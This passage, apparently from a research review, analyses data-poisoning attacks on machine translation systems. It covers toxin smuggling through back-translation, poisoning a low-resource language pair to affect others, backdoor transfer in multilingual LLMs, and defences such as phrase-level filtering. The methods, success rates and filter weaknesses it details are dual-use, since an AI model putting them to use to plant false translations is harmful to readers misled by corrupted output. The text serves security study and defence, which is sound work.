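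*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found less even results across models in translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. In a set of translations selected for looking wrong, omission or truncation was the most common kind of major error, with 52 cases, most of them from Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind, so the choice of reverse model evidently still matters a great deal. Because of how the translations were selected, the counts don't measure how often models omit text in general.

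Better models should make smuggling harder, but they do not rule it out. The attacker can try many sentences and keep those whose toxin the model omits, so a low average omission rate does not guarantee safety. If 2% of candidates lose their toxin, each usable sentence takes 50 attempts on average. At 0.2% it takes 500, which is tedious for a person but easy for a program, especially if a language model can write variations on each success. None of these tests measured how often a model drops one hostile word next to a name while translating everything else, which is the rate that matters for this attack. Many of the omissions in their results could be whole clauses or passages.

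A safety-trained language model may refuse to translate insults. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of requests to translate user-written text, and up to 8% when the instructions asked it to preserve profanity. A refusal does not help a smuggling attack, because the name is lost along with the toxin. It might protect the developer, who would presumably discard the sentence. But *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that fine-tuning a language model for translation made refusals rarer, and a mild toxin such as "useless" is unlikely to provoke one. A model that softened the insult without refusing would be much more useful to an attacker, but how often that happens is an open question.

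Many developers also filter their synthetic pairs now. Alastruey and colleagues filtered theirs by embedding similarity and other signals, keeping about 230 million of 400 million sentences. They kept roughly 30% of the text in high-resource languages but 70% in low-resource ones, so the filter removed the smallest share where clean text is scarcest. It is unclear whether one missing adjective would lower the similarity enough for the filter to reject a pair.

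Other automatic checks have similar limits. *M²PO* (2025) notes that fluent language often masks omissions, and finds that standard quality scores are unreliable for translations that cover only part of the source. Word alignment is more direct because it looks for words without a counterpart. In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026), the best method scored 0.87 at locating omissions in English-to-German translations and 0.80 in Japanese-to-Chinese ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smuggled sentences have already passed an alignment check of the opposite kind, so they should be among the easier omissions to find.

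A language model can also check translations. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's researchers had a model compare each synthetic translation with its source and score it out of 100. The model rewrote translations that scored below 75, and the researchers discarded those that failed a second check. In back-translation, this procedure could make a poisoned pair harmless by restoring a missing insult. However, a long passage with one missing word might still score above 75, and the report warns that a model may score its own translations too highly.

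Research on synthetic data for chatbots is more reassuring, but for a reason that does not apply to back-translation. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models and used them to generate training data for other models. Less than 0.1% of the generated data contained the poison, because hardly any of the questions put to the models touched on the poisoned subject (at most 0.24% in the datasets they examined). The attacker could not choose the questions, so poisoning the first model more heavily did not help.

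In back-translation, the collected sentences serve as the queries to the reverse model. If an attacker publishes a thousand sentences about Einstein and the developer collects them, the reverse model will translate them all. The reverse model does not have to be poisoned, since the poison is already in the human-written half of each pair. Liang and colleagues also found a way to spread poison through unrelated queries, by hiding it inside otherwise harmless training examples. An attacker who targets back-translation does not need this method, because the developer's pipeline already feeds the poisoned sentences to the reverse model.

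## Poisoning one language pair to affect another

The attacks on German-to-English systems involve a model that translates in only one direction. Many current systems use a single network for dozens or hundreds of languages, so text planted in one language pair trains the same parameters the network uses for all the others. An attacker could therefore poison a pair that few people check in order to affect one that many people use.

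### Why an error can cross languages

To train a multilingual model, developers merge the sentence pairs for all its languages and add tags that name a sentence's language or the language the model should produce. The languages share the network's parameters and a single vocabulary of words and word pieces. This sharing helps languages with little text, because a model can use what it learned from Indonesian when it translates Javanese. The model can also translate between two languages that it never saw paired in training. The same sharing can spread a false association from one language pair to another.

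Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe the translation of a word by the probability

p(t | s, c, l)

where s is the source word, t its translation, c the context and l the language tag. Malay and Indonesian both write "teh" for tea, for example, and the context and tag normally help the model work out which language it is reading and which one to produce. In the researchers' account, enough poisoned pairs increase the influence of s until the model ignores c and l. The false translation then appears wherever the source word does, whatever the language pair.

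### Three ways to poison Malay-Javanese

The team, which shares three members with the one that devised smuggling, trained Transformers on English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. The corpus came from a WMT competition in 2021 and had 98.78 million sentence pairs covering 30 translation directions. More than half of it, 54.08 million pairs, was Indonesian-English. Only 430,000 pairs were Malay-Javanese, and the researchers put all their poison there. They then measured its effect on translation from Indonesian into English. (They acknowledge that Malay-Javanese is not a truly low-resource pair, and that they used it to stand in for one.)

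They compared three kinds of poison, which they illustrate with an attack that turns "tea" into "coffee":

- In word insertion, they took an unrelated pair, a question about why someone won't come out, and put "teh" into the Malay sentence and "coffee" at a similar place in the Javanese one. The result makes no sense in either language.
- In word replacement, they took a pair that really was about tea, "Would you like some tea?", and changed only the Javanese word for tea to "coffee".
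- In whole-sentence injection, they took an Indonesian sentence meaning "I like to drink tea", paired it with the English "I like to drink coffee", and filed the pair as Malay-Javanese.

In all three, the toxin is an English word, which looks out of place in a Javanese sentence but natural in the English translations the attacker wants to corrupt. Anyone who reads Javanese would notice it, so the attack relies on few such people inspecting the data and on developers having few automatic tools for the language.

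A small corpus has few sentences containing a particular rare word, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write clean sentence pairs, which they then altered for word replacement and whole-sentence injection. For word insertion, they used existing pairs.

### How far the false translations spread

In the main experiment, the researchers attacked eight words at once, including "Einstein" (which became "Dopey Einstein"), "Ford" (which became "Tesla") and the Indonesian words for "slingshot" and "old". They translated 100 Wikipedia sentences for each word and counted the attack as successful if the toxin appeared anywhere in the output. The table gives the average success rates with 1,024 poisoned pairs for models trained from scratch.

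| Direction | Word insertion | Word replacement | Whole-sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to English | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Indonesian to English | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

The researchers also fine-tuned M2M-100, an existing model for 100 languages, on the same data. The attack's success rates were 13.1% to 16.9% from Indonesian into English and 14.3% to 39.4% from Malay into Javanese. The correct translations the model had learned in pre-training gave it little protection, as with the fine-tuned systems that Xu and colleagues attacked.

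These results only partly support the idea that poison makes a model ignore the language tag. If it did, Malay "teh" would become "coffee" about as often in English translations as in Javanese ones. But with word replacement, the attack succeeded more than ten times as often into Javanese, the language of the poisoned translations, as into English. In a separate test, the tagging scheme also affected how well the attack worked. When the only tag was on the source sentence and named the target language, directions into Javanese became more vulnerable. When the source sentence and the translation were each tagged with their own language, the attack succeeded more often from Malay into English and Indonesian than under the other schemes. Wang and colleagues attribute both effects to the model associating the toxin with the tags, so it is evidently still using them.

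Oddly, an attack through Malay worked better on translations from Indonesian into English than on those from Malay into English. The choice of words probably explains much of this. The Indonesian figures cover all eight words, while the Malay figures leave out "katapel" (slingshot) and "religius" (religious), which the researchers treat as Indonesian words that Malay does not use. These two seem to have been among the easiest to attack. In sample translations for four of the words, the model poisoned by word insertion produced "With the snowfall he had" for a sentence about a slingshot and turned "religiously" into "irreligious". It translated "Einstein" and the word for "stage" correctly.

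If the attack always worked on one word and never on the other seven, the average would be 12.5%, close to the 13% in the table. So an attacker targeting a particular name can't conclude that the attack would work on about one sentence in eight.

The counting rule may also inflate the rates slightly. One attack replaced "old" with "new", and a correct translation of a sentence about something old may well contain "new" somewhere else. The researchers report success rates only for poisoned models, so it is unclear how many successes were accidental.

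### What the 0.01% refers to

According to the study's abstract, putting less than 0.01% of poisoned data into a low-resource language pair achieves an average success rate of 20% in high-resource pairs. The wording suggests a share of the 430,000 Malay-Javanese sentence pairs, but the percentage is correct only as a share of the whole corpus of 98.78 million, most of which has nothing to do with Malay or Javanese. The paper does not make clear whether the 1,024 poisoned pairs were the total for all eight words or the number for each. If 1,024 was the total, the poison made up 0.001% of the corpus and about 0.24% of the Malay-Javanese data. If it was the number for each word, the total was 8,192 pairs, or 0.008% of the corpus and 1.9% of the Malay-Javanese data.

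Only whole-sentence injection into a model trained from scratch reached the 20%. The poison in that attack consists of Indonesian sentences with English translations, labelled as Malay-Javanese, although the researchers describe the result in the introduction as an attack on a pair in which neither language was poisoned. It is less surprising that such pairs affect translation from Indonesian into English. Word insertion and word replacement, which achieved about 13%, are better evidence that poison crosses languages.

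Percentages of the corpus also understate how often the model was trained on the poison, because developers usually sample smaller language pairs more often than their size would warrant, to help small languages. The researchers did this with temperature sampling, in which the chance of drawing an example from a language pair with n sentence pairs is usually proportional to n^(1/T). At the temperature used in this experiment, T = 1.5, the model would be trained on each Malay-Javanese example about five times as often as each Indonesian-English one.

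Giving small language pairs extra weight in training seems to help the attack mostly in pairs close to the poisoned one. When the researchers sampled all language pairs equally often, which favours small ones even more, attack success rose to its highest level from Malay into Javanese and English but fell to its lowest from Indonesian into English.

### Effects on ordinary translation

Word insertion and word replacement left general translation quality almost unchanged. An unpoisoned model trained from scratch scored 16.0 BLEU from Malay into Javanese and 33.7 from Indonesian into English. With word insertion, the scores were 16.1 and 33.6. Word replacement raised the Malay-Javanese score to 16.5, probably because it added well-written sentences to a small, noisy corpus.

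Whole-sentence injection lowered the Malay-Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2 in the model trained from scratch, and from 17.0 to 13.2 in the fine-tuned one. The researchers attribute this to the amount of text in other languages that they had put in the Malay-Javanese data. A developer would notice the drop in that direction's own score but not in the average over all directions, which stayed at 20.6. A loss of 4.8 points in one of 30 directions lowers the average by only 0.16.

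The researchers also asked native speakers to rate 50 translations from English into Malay and 50 into Indonesian on a ten-point scale. They compared an unpoisoned model with one poisoned by word insertion. With poisoning, accuracy fell from 7.7 to 7.6 in Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 in Indonesian. Fluency fell from 6.2 to 6.0 in Malay and rose from 9.0 to 9.1 in Indonesian. These ratings suggest that the poisoned model remained usable, but they don't cover Malay-Javanese or Indonesian-English, the two pairs that matter most to the attack.

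### Why common filters missed the poison

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the poison would survive two common filters. The first used a small language identification classifier, which recognises 176 languages, to estimate how likely each sentence was to be in its labelled language. The second used LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder, to score how similar the two sentences in a pair were, adjusting for how close each sentence is to its neighbours in general.

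They removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the data with each filter in turn. If a filter could not tell poisoned pairs from clean ones at all, about 80% of the poisoned pairs would remain.

| Kind of poison | Survived language identification | Survived LASER |
|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 76.07% | 90.71% |
| Word replacement | 99.85% | 97.09% |
| Whole-sentence injection | 50.71% | 99.99% |

LASER filtering removed less of the poison here than discarding a fifth of the data at random would have. Language identification removed about half of the injected sentences, which were in the wrong languages, but very few of the replacements. A developer who applied both filters would still keep nearly all of the replacements.

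Whole-sentence injection scored well on LASER because an Indonesian sentence and its English translation with one wrong word have almost the same meaning, and LASER does not check whether the sentences are in the labelled languages. Replacement pairs probably scored well because GPT-3.5 wrote them. The researchers suggest this as the reason for the pairs' high language-identification scores, since the generated sentences were simpler and cleaner than the crawled ones.

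Inserting random words raised the similarity scores in Malay-Javanese, although it should make two sentences less alike. The researchers did not see this increase in Indonesian-English, where they poisoned a sample of the same size. They connect the difference to the noise in text that LASER has mined for low-resource languages, but did not test why the scores went up.

Their examples suggest one possible reason. Many of the original pairs are fragments, such as software menu labels, or sentences that barely correspond, so adding "Einstein" to one side and "Dopey Einstein" to the other gives the two sides something in common. The encoder may also represent Indonesian and English words more reliably than Javanese ones, so the added words dominate the comparison. Neither effect would help with clean, well-matched pairs, where a stray word can only make the match worse.

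A filter that removes the worst fifth of a corpus catches poisoned text only if that text is worse than the rest. It may not stand out in low-resource corpora, since Kreutzer and colleagues found that some contained hardly any usable text. Defences that need a good language model are also hard to use, because few low-resource languages have one.

### Which words carry over

In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the researchers used word insertion to attack ten examples of each of seven kinds of target. The targets included nouns and adjectives found in both Malay and Indonesian, nouns and adjectives found only in Indonesian, numbers, and nonsense strings such as "ky".

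| Target | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nouns | 84.3% | 58.2% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian-only nouns | – | 39.9% | 32.0% |
| Shared adjectives | 60.2% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| Indonesian-only adjectives | – | 55.5% | 19.0% |
| Numbers with a digit changed | 35.9% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Numbers with something added | 57.8% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Nonsense strings | 90.9% | 49.9% | 10.2% |

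In translation from Indonesian into English, words shared with Malay were harder to attack than words unique to Indonesian. The researchers' explanation is that poisoned examples of a shared word collide with clean pairs from both languages. A word the model has rarely or never seen in Malay text also causes a larger correction during training. Numbers are the extreme case because they look the same in nearly every language and models learn to copy them.

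Clean pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. The pattern reverses for nouns in translation from Indonesian into Javanese, where shared nouns were easier to attack. If clean pairs explained everything, nonsense strings inserted as triggers, like "cf", should carry over best, because they occur in almost no clean text. But they worked 90.9% of the time in the poisoned pair and only 10.2% from Indonesian into English. With 54 million Indonesian-English pairs, the model may have learned to copy or skip unfamiliar strings in that direction, and a few thousand pairs in another language would not easily change that.

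Adding more poisoned examples did not make the attack much more successful beyond the poisoned language pair. As the researchers added more, the success rate rose for translation from Malay into Javanese and from Indonesian into Javanese, but stayed between 20% and 30% in the other directions they measured. From Indonesian into English, success averaged 13.5% in the larger test, about the same as in the first experiment, which used a quarter as many poisoned examples and different words. This limits what an attacker can gain from a larger campaign, but it also means that a developer who removes only some of the poison may not reduce the effect in the other directions.

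### Poison in a different script

The clearest evidence of how poisoning one language pair affects others comes from Tamil, the only one of the six languages not written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers added poisoned sentence pairs to the Tamil-Javanese data, the smallest part of the corpus with about 70,000 pairs. The ten targets included names such as "Albert Einstein", the word for "vaccine" (which became "harmful vaccine") and the number 62 (which became 62,300).

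The attack succeeded about 90% of the time from Tamil into Javanese. It also succeeded about 62% of the time from Tamil into English and Indonesian, although the training data for those two pairs was not poisoned. One Tamil sentence about an accident with at least 62 deaths was translated into English as "At least 62,300 people died". The success rate was low from English into Javanese and zero from English into Indonesian.

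This pattern suggests that the model linked the toxin to a word's written form rather than its meaning. The Tamil spelling of Einstein's name appears only in Tamil sentences, so the false translation appeared in every language the model translated Tamil into. It did not affect "Einstein" in Latin letters. The rates were probably so high because the corpus has only 3.62 million clean pairs with Tamil, across all five combinations, to counteract the poison.

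The harm from such an attack would therefore fall mainly on people who use the poisoned language. The study stresses the risk to high-resource languages, but outside the poisoned pair, the attack succeeded most often on text written in Tamil, one of the languages with the least data. An attacker could not reach Indonesian readers of English text through Tamil, at least with a model like this one.

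### Conflicting results from language models

Language models have shown much stronger transfer in some experiments and none in others. These experiments are only indirect evidence about translation, because the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions or classify text, and mostly used inserted triggers.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TUBA*, poisoned the examples from which models learn to follow instructions. They appended a sentence such as "I like this topic." to requests and paired those requests with a hateful reply. They tested the model with the same sentence translated into other languages. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, they used 12 languages and poisoned 20% of the examples in one or two of them. When they poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese, the attack succeeded 71.3% of the time on average across all 12. Across their attacks, transfer was weakest to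 German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which the researchers attribute to these languages being absent from BLOOM's pre-training data.

After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned French or Chinese examples, it refused ordinary requests containing the trigger more than 99% of the time on average across the 12 languages. In one version of the attack, the model learned to refuse any request that mentioned Obama, so no trigger had to be inserted. This version worked almost perfectly even in languages with other scripts, whereas poisoning the translation model through Tamil had no effect in such languages. GPT-4o apparently linked the different spellings of his name to the same person.

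But a refusal is easier to transfer than a false translation, because a model can already refuse in every language it handles, while a mistranslation requires a particular wrong word in each one. Poisoned examples also made up a fifth of the fine-tuning set, a far larger share than in any of the translation experiments.

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transfer on three smaller models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on English, Chinese and French examples and poisoned either the English or the Chinese ones so that the answers mentioned McDonald's. The attack had a 0% success rate in all 24 tests in languages whose examples were not poisoned. They suggest that small models may not connect languages closely enough for a backdoor to spread.

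This is weak evidence against transfer, because the attack sometimes failed even in the poisoned language. When the researchers poisoned the English training examples of a 3-billion-parameter model, only about 1% of its English answers mentioned McDonald's, which left almost nothing to transfer. They also describe no trigger in the requests, so they may not have tested the same kind of attack as He and colleagues.

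Model size can't explain all the disagreement. In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate the toxicity of text, and inserted the word "Google" as a trigger. In Aya, a model designed for many languages, the backdoor hardly ever worked outside the poisoned language. In Llama 3.1, a backdoor planted in English worked 68.2% of the time in Portuguese and 57.2% in German, but only 2.2% in Hindi. Aya's resistance is evidence against the idea that better multilingual models always transfer backdoors more readily.

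For translation systems built on language models, the most important open question is whether poisoned text containing a name in one script can affect translations of that name from another script. If such systems connect spellings across scripts as GPT-4o does, poisoned Tamil text about a politician could also affect translations from English, although this did not happen in the smaller model. None of these studies tested a false translation in that setting.

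## Whether deployed translation systems can be attacked

None of the studies described so far carried out a complete attack, from publishing a web page to causing a targeted mistranslation in a public translation service. Xu and colleagues came closest by attacking Facebook's winning entry in the 2019 competition. Two of the researchers worked at Facebook, but they poisoned their own copies of the system. The back-translation study by Wang and colleagues also used systems the researchers had trained themselves. Neither study reports a real attack by anyone else.

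*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes backdooring a commercial model by sending poisoned examples through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. However, this changed only the researchers' private copy of the model, and the backdoor worked only when a trigger was inserted into the input.

The lack of a full demonstration is weak evidence that the attack would fail. To attempt one, researchers would have to publish false text that other people's systems might learn from, and few would consider that ethical. The lack of known victims doesn't show that the attack would fail either, because a false translation of an obscure name would look like an ordinary error.

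### Which steps researchers have tested

| Step | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| A crawler collects the altered pages | Not tested |
| Mining software extracts the altered pairs | One miner and one false translation, offline |
| Back-translation drops the toxin | The researchers' own reverse models and Google Translate |
| The developer's filters keep the text | Older public filters, but no company's private ones |
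| The model learns the false translation | Small systems and one trained on 29.6 million pairs |
| The developer releases the model without noticing | BLEU scores and one small human evaluation |

Losses at each step multiply. Xu and colleagues call it highly costly to plant the 4,096 pairs with which their attack on "immigrants" usually succeeded, and estimate that this might take dozens of web pages. That estimate looks low, because if about 35% of planted pairs survive mining, as in their test, an attacker would have to publish about 11,600 for 4,096 to remain, or more than 230 on each of 50 pages. The researchers suggest putting many altered sentences on one page, but the pages in their mining test had only one each. A page that mentions illegal immigrants hundreds of times might be much easier to filter out.

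### What stands in an attacker's way

First, a crawler might not collect the attacker's pages. *Issue #134*, a commentary from the translation company RWS, questions how sure an attacker could be that the pages would be collected, though it accepts that Common Crawl might pick them up. Some developers also discard pages before reading them. Alastruey and colleagues filtered Common Crawl by web address to remove low-quality pages, and such a filter could exclude a newly created site.

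Attackers also don't know what data and filters a commercial service uses. More is known about open models, but even Alastruey and colleagues say their description of the data is not detailed enough for others to replicate the training. Wang and colleagues point out that attackers have less to guess when a system is trained with back-translation. An attacker could probably use the commercial service itself, translating in the opposite direction, as a stand-in for the model that produces the back-translations, if the company back-translates with something close to its public system.

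Even if the text gets into a corpus, it may take years to affect a translator. Google released TranslateGemma in January 2026, but the web text for its synthetic translations came from MADLAD-400, a corpus published in 2023, so text planted later could not have reached the model through that corpus. An attacker hoping to influence a particular election would have to act long before it, without knowing when the developer would next train a model. Developers also reuse corpora for years, so one poisoned corpus can affect many models. ParaCrawl supplied training data for the 2019 competition system and, six years later, for a new translator from the Chinese company Tencent.

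The attacker gets no feedback before release and can't add more poison if the first attempt was too small. For well-known names, the amount needed is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how many clean pairs the developer has collected.

### Why some targets are easier

Xu and colleagues answer the last of these objections by pointing to new and rare names, which have few clean pairs to compete with the poison. Fewer people read about such names, so an attack on them would usually do less harm. It could do more if the person is obscure when the crawler collects the text but famous by the time people use the model. The delay would then help the attacker, but the attacker would have to guess who will become famous. The advantage would last only until the developer retrained the system on newer text with correct translations of the name.

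Wang and colleagues argue that systems for low-resource languages may also be vulnerable, because developers are likely to use all the text they can find, including text from dubious sources. They tested this only by simulating a low-resource language with a small German corpus, and left real low-resource languages to future work.

Alastruey and colleagues describe data that gives the argument some support. For many of their languages, the only parallel text is the Bible, which has no clean sentence pairs that mention a modern politician or company. They also set a separate language-identification threshold for each language, because a uniform one would reject too much text in the smaller languages. But not every developer relies on web text for such languages. For the lower-resource languages it added to TranslateGemma, Google used human translations from two existing datasets, one covering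 123 languages and the other 170. At the fine-tuning stage, these languages may be better protected than German, whose training data included machine translations of web text.

Many organisations fine-tune a released model on their own data, and a few dozen poisoned pairs can be enough at that stage, as with the 2019 system. The attacker then avoids the long wait for a large company to retrain, but still has to get text into a particular organisation's data, which may come mostly from its own documents. A successful attack would also affect only the people who use that organisation's version.

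### Mistranslations that looked like attacks

Commercial services have made errors that resemble the results of poisoning. In 2016, news organisations reported that Google Translate was turning the Ukrainian for "Russian Federation" into the Russian for "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2023, Instagram's automatic translation added "terrorist" to the profiles of some users who had described themselves as Palestinian. In 2025, Meta's software translated a condolence message from the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka as an announcement of the minister's own death.

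The "Mordor" error replaced a term and the "terrorist" error added one, as a poisoned phrase might. The death notice is less like a poisoned phrase, because the software confused who had died in one particular message. None of the three is evidence of poisoning, since nobody showed that an attacker had planted text to cause it. Ordinary text could also explain the first two. Many Ukrainians were already calling Russia "Mordor" online, and news reports often use "Palestinian" and "terrorist" close together. To find out whether an attacker or ordinary text caused an error, someone would have to trace it to particular training examples, which outsiders can't do with a commercial service.

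These errors became known because users complained, and they were unusually easy to notice. Each involved a shocking claim about a prominent person, country or group, and some of the people affected could read both languages. An attack that made a system describe a phone as "great" instead of "poor" might attract no complaints.

Google and Meta corrected the errors soon after they became public, so a provider that knows about a false translation can act quickly. Some newer models make this easier. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes "terminology intervention", which lets users control how the model translates particular terms. A correction like this may hide the false translation without removing what the model has learned. The error could reappear with another form of the word or in another language pair.

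Ordinary translation errors can also make an attack harder to notice. *Do Not Change Me* (Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek, 2025) tested whether translation systems copy items such as web addresses and phone numbers unchanged, using 36,000 machine-written sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian. Google Translate preserved 98.4% of the phone numbers but only 88.5% of the web addresses and 85.7% of the email addresses. A provider who received a complaint about a wrong web address would therefore have little reason to suspect an attacker. It would be more suspicious if the system kept adding the same false address to the same organisation's name, as a poisoned system would.

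### How newer translators learn

The translation attacks described so far targeted networks built specifically for translation and trained mostly on sentence pairs. Many newer translators start as general language models. Wang and colleagues said they left such translators out of their multilingual study partly because these performed worse than conventional ones, especially in low-resource languages. That reason is out of date, because Tencent's translators, which are built on a language model, ranked first in 30 of 31 language pairs in the 2025 WMT competition, according to *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025).

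A language model can learn to translate before any translation-specific training, because some web pages contain the same text in two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English paired with German, Spanish or French, with and without the documents they had identified as bilingual. These documents made up only about 2% of the corpus, but removing them lowered the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8.

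The researchers then added back one kind of bilingual document at a time. Documents that mixed languages but contained no translations raised the score only to 12.4. Documents with translations raised it to 20.2, although they made up about 14% of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3% of the whole corpus. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model learns from these documents which words correspond to each other. The models trained without bilingual text usually kept the general meaning but lost details, such as the word "immediately".

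This gives an attacker another possible way to poison the model. A page that contains both a sentence and its false translation could enter pre-training as a single document, without passing through a bitext miner. The poison would also be in the small part of the corpus from which the model learns word correspondences. But the experiment did not include false translations, and these small models may depend more on such pages than large ones do. Some of these pages are also not easy to alter. The researchers found that the largest English-French sources of translated text were mainly academic sites, dictionaries and travel sites.

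Some developers add parallel text on purpose. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that it made up 0.16% of the pre-training data for the language model PolyLM and just under 1% for the English-Finnish model Poro. The paper's experiments use bilingual text in more than 500 languages. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) finds that such text helps most at the end of training, and that models largely forget it if it comes at the beginning. False translations would probably follow the same pattern, consistent with what Xu and colleagues found about fine-tuning. *Just Go Parallel* also finds that training a model to translate in one direction doesn't teach it to translate in the other. A false German-to-English translation might therefore leave English-to-German unaffected, unless the developer trains on each pair in both directions.

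### What later training might remove

Tencent trained its translator in several stages and introduced web text early. After general pre-training, the developers continued training it on monolingual web text and public parallel corpora, including ParaCrawl. They filtered the parallel text with CometKiwi, a model that estimates translation quality without a reference translation. They then fine-tuned the translator on about 3 million pairs from test sets, human translators and another language model, followed by a more carefully selected set of about 268,000 pairs. Human experts checked pairs in this last set whose quality scores varied widely between rounds.

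Like other clean fine-tuning, this would probably remove a false translation of a common phrase but might leave one of an obscure name. The human check adds limited protection, because a poisoned pair could skip it by consistently receiving high scores if the scoring models failed to detect the altered word.

The last training stage for both Hunyuan-MT and TranslateGemma is reinforcement learning, which rewards translations that other models score highly. None of the attacked translation systems used it. This stage should weaken the attack if the target phrase comes up during training and the scoring models give the false translation a low score. Otherwise, the false translation may remain.

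The choice of scores matters too. Google used one scoring model that marks individual errors within a translation, so it could penalise a single false word. Another measures overlap with a reference translation written by Gemini, and would reward the false word if the reference contained it. Tencent added a reward for using the same key terms as the reference, which should protect names if the reference is correct. Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, used no references during reinforcement learning. They averaged the scores of two quality-estimation models, then blended the resulting model with the version from before reinforcement learning. The blending might partly restore a false translation that the scores had suppressed, but this is untested.

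Such scores may not protect names. TranslateGemma got worse at names in Japanese-to-English translation even though Google had trained it for general quality.

Poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data should still teach these translators the wrong word, and clean pairs for the same phrase should still counteract them. The number of poisoned pairs needed is much less certain, because a language model has often been trained on ordinary text about a person or company before it is trained on any translation of the name. That earlier training might make a false translation harder to teach, or it might only help the model produce the false phrase fluently.

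No one appears to have published a test of targeted mistranslation without an inserted trigger in a translator of this kind. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the user's input unchanged, and note that most poisoning attacks modify it. Such a test looks feasible because Han and colleagues have released their models and code. Researchers could fine-tune a private copy on data that includes poisoned pairs, then check whether the false translation persists after reinforcement learning.

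## Defences and how well they work

A developer can remove poisoned text from the corpus before training, limit what the model learns from it during training, or check the translations afterwards. Some defences work even when the developer does not suspect an attack, while others help only if the developer already knows or guesses which phrase the attacker chose.

| Stage | Defence | What the defender must already know | Tested on poisoned translation systems? |
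|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Phrase-level filtering (DOA) | Nothing about the attack | Yes |
| Before training | Reading the least natural text first | Nothing about the attack | No, only on film reviews |
| Before training | Searching for examples similar to known errors | The target phrase | No, only on film reviews |
| Before training | Searching for odd words near names | Which names to protect | No |
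| During training | Adding verified clean pairs | Which phrases to protect | Yes |
| During training | Fine-tuning on clean data | Which data is clean | Yes |
| During training | Stopping early | When to stop | No, only on film reviews |
| During training | Giving parallel text more weight | That the parallel text is clean | Yes |
| In use | Removing suspicious words from the input | Nothing about the attack | Yes, but it suits inserted triggers |
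| In use | Detecting critical errors | Nothing about the attack | No |
| In use | Supplying the correct name | The correct translation | No |

### Filtering the training data

Standard mining filters score each sentence pair as a whole. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter called Detect Outlier Alignment (DOA), which examines short phrases instead. DOA looks for two signs of poisoning together: English words without a proper counterpart in the source sentence, and English that reads less naturally than it should. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the smuggling attack.

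It works in five steps:

1. A word-alignment program estimates which source and English words correspond in each sentence pair.
2. From these alignments, DOA collects phrase pairs, which are short stretches of source text with the English that goes with them. In a poisoned corpus, the German "Einwanderer" would appear with "immigrants" but also with "illegal immigrants", because "illegal" has no German word of its own and ends up attached to its neighbour. DOA skips phrase pairs that occur ten times or fewer.
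3. For each remaining phrase pair, it takes a sample of the sentences that contain it and edits the English. It deletes each word of the phrase in turn, deletes the whole phrase, and replaces the phrase with the most common other translation of the same source words.
4. GPT-2 large, an English language model from 2019, scores each sentence for fluency before and after the edit. A phrase pair is suspicious if a deletion improves the score by at least 1 point in 90% of the sampled sentences, or if the replacement improves it by at least 4 points in 80% of them.
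5. DOA discards every sentence pair that contains a suspicious phrase pair.

The researchers considered repairing the sentences but thought this too difficult, partly because a repair might leave some of a longer toxin in place.

They tested DOA on small German-to-English and Czech-to-English systems trained on talk transcripts. For additions, they attacked eight phrases: Albert Einstein, Shakespeare, CNN, the New York Times, and the words for immigrant, refugee, vaccine and virus. Short toxins were single words, as in "useless vaccine", and long ones were phrases such as "who was a reprobate". They used 64 poisoned pairs for each addition to parallel text and 1,024 poisoned sentences for each attack through back-translation. They translated 100 test sentences for each case and counted an attack as successful if the toxin appeared in the translation.

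| Attack | German, no defence | German, with DOA | Czech, no defence | Czech, with DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, short toxin | 89.1% | 20.0% | 89.3% | 23.3% |
| Addition, long toxin | 83.0% | 41.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Replacement | 57.9% | 40.5% | 47.0% | 37.0% |
| Injection, short toxin | 34.1% | 5.2% | 38.4% | 12.5% |
| Smuggling, short toxin | 63.8% | 10.7% | 63.8% | 32.3% |

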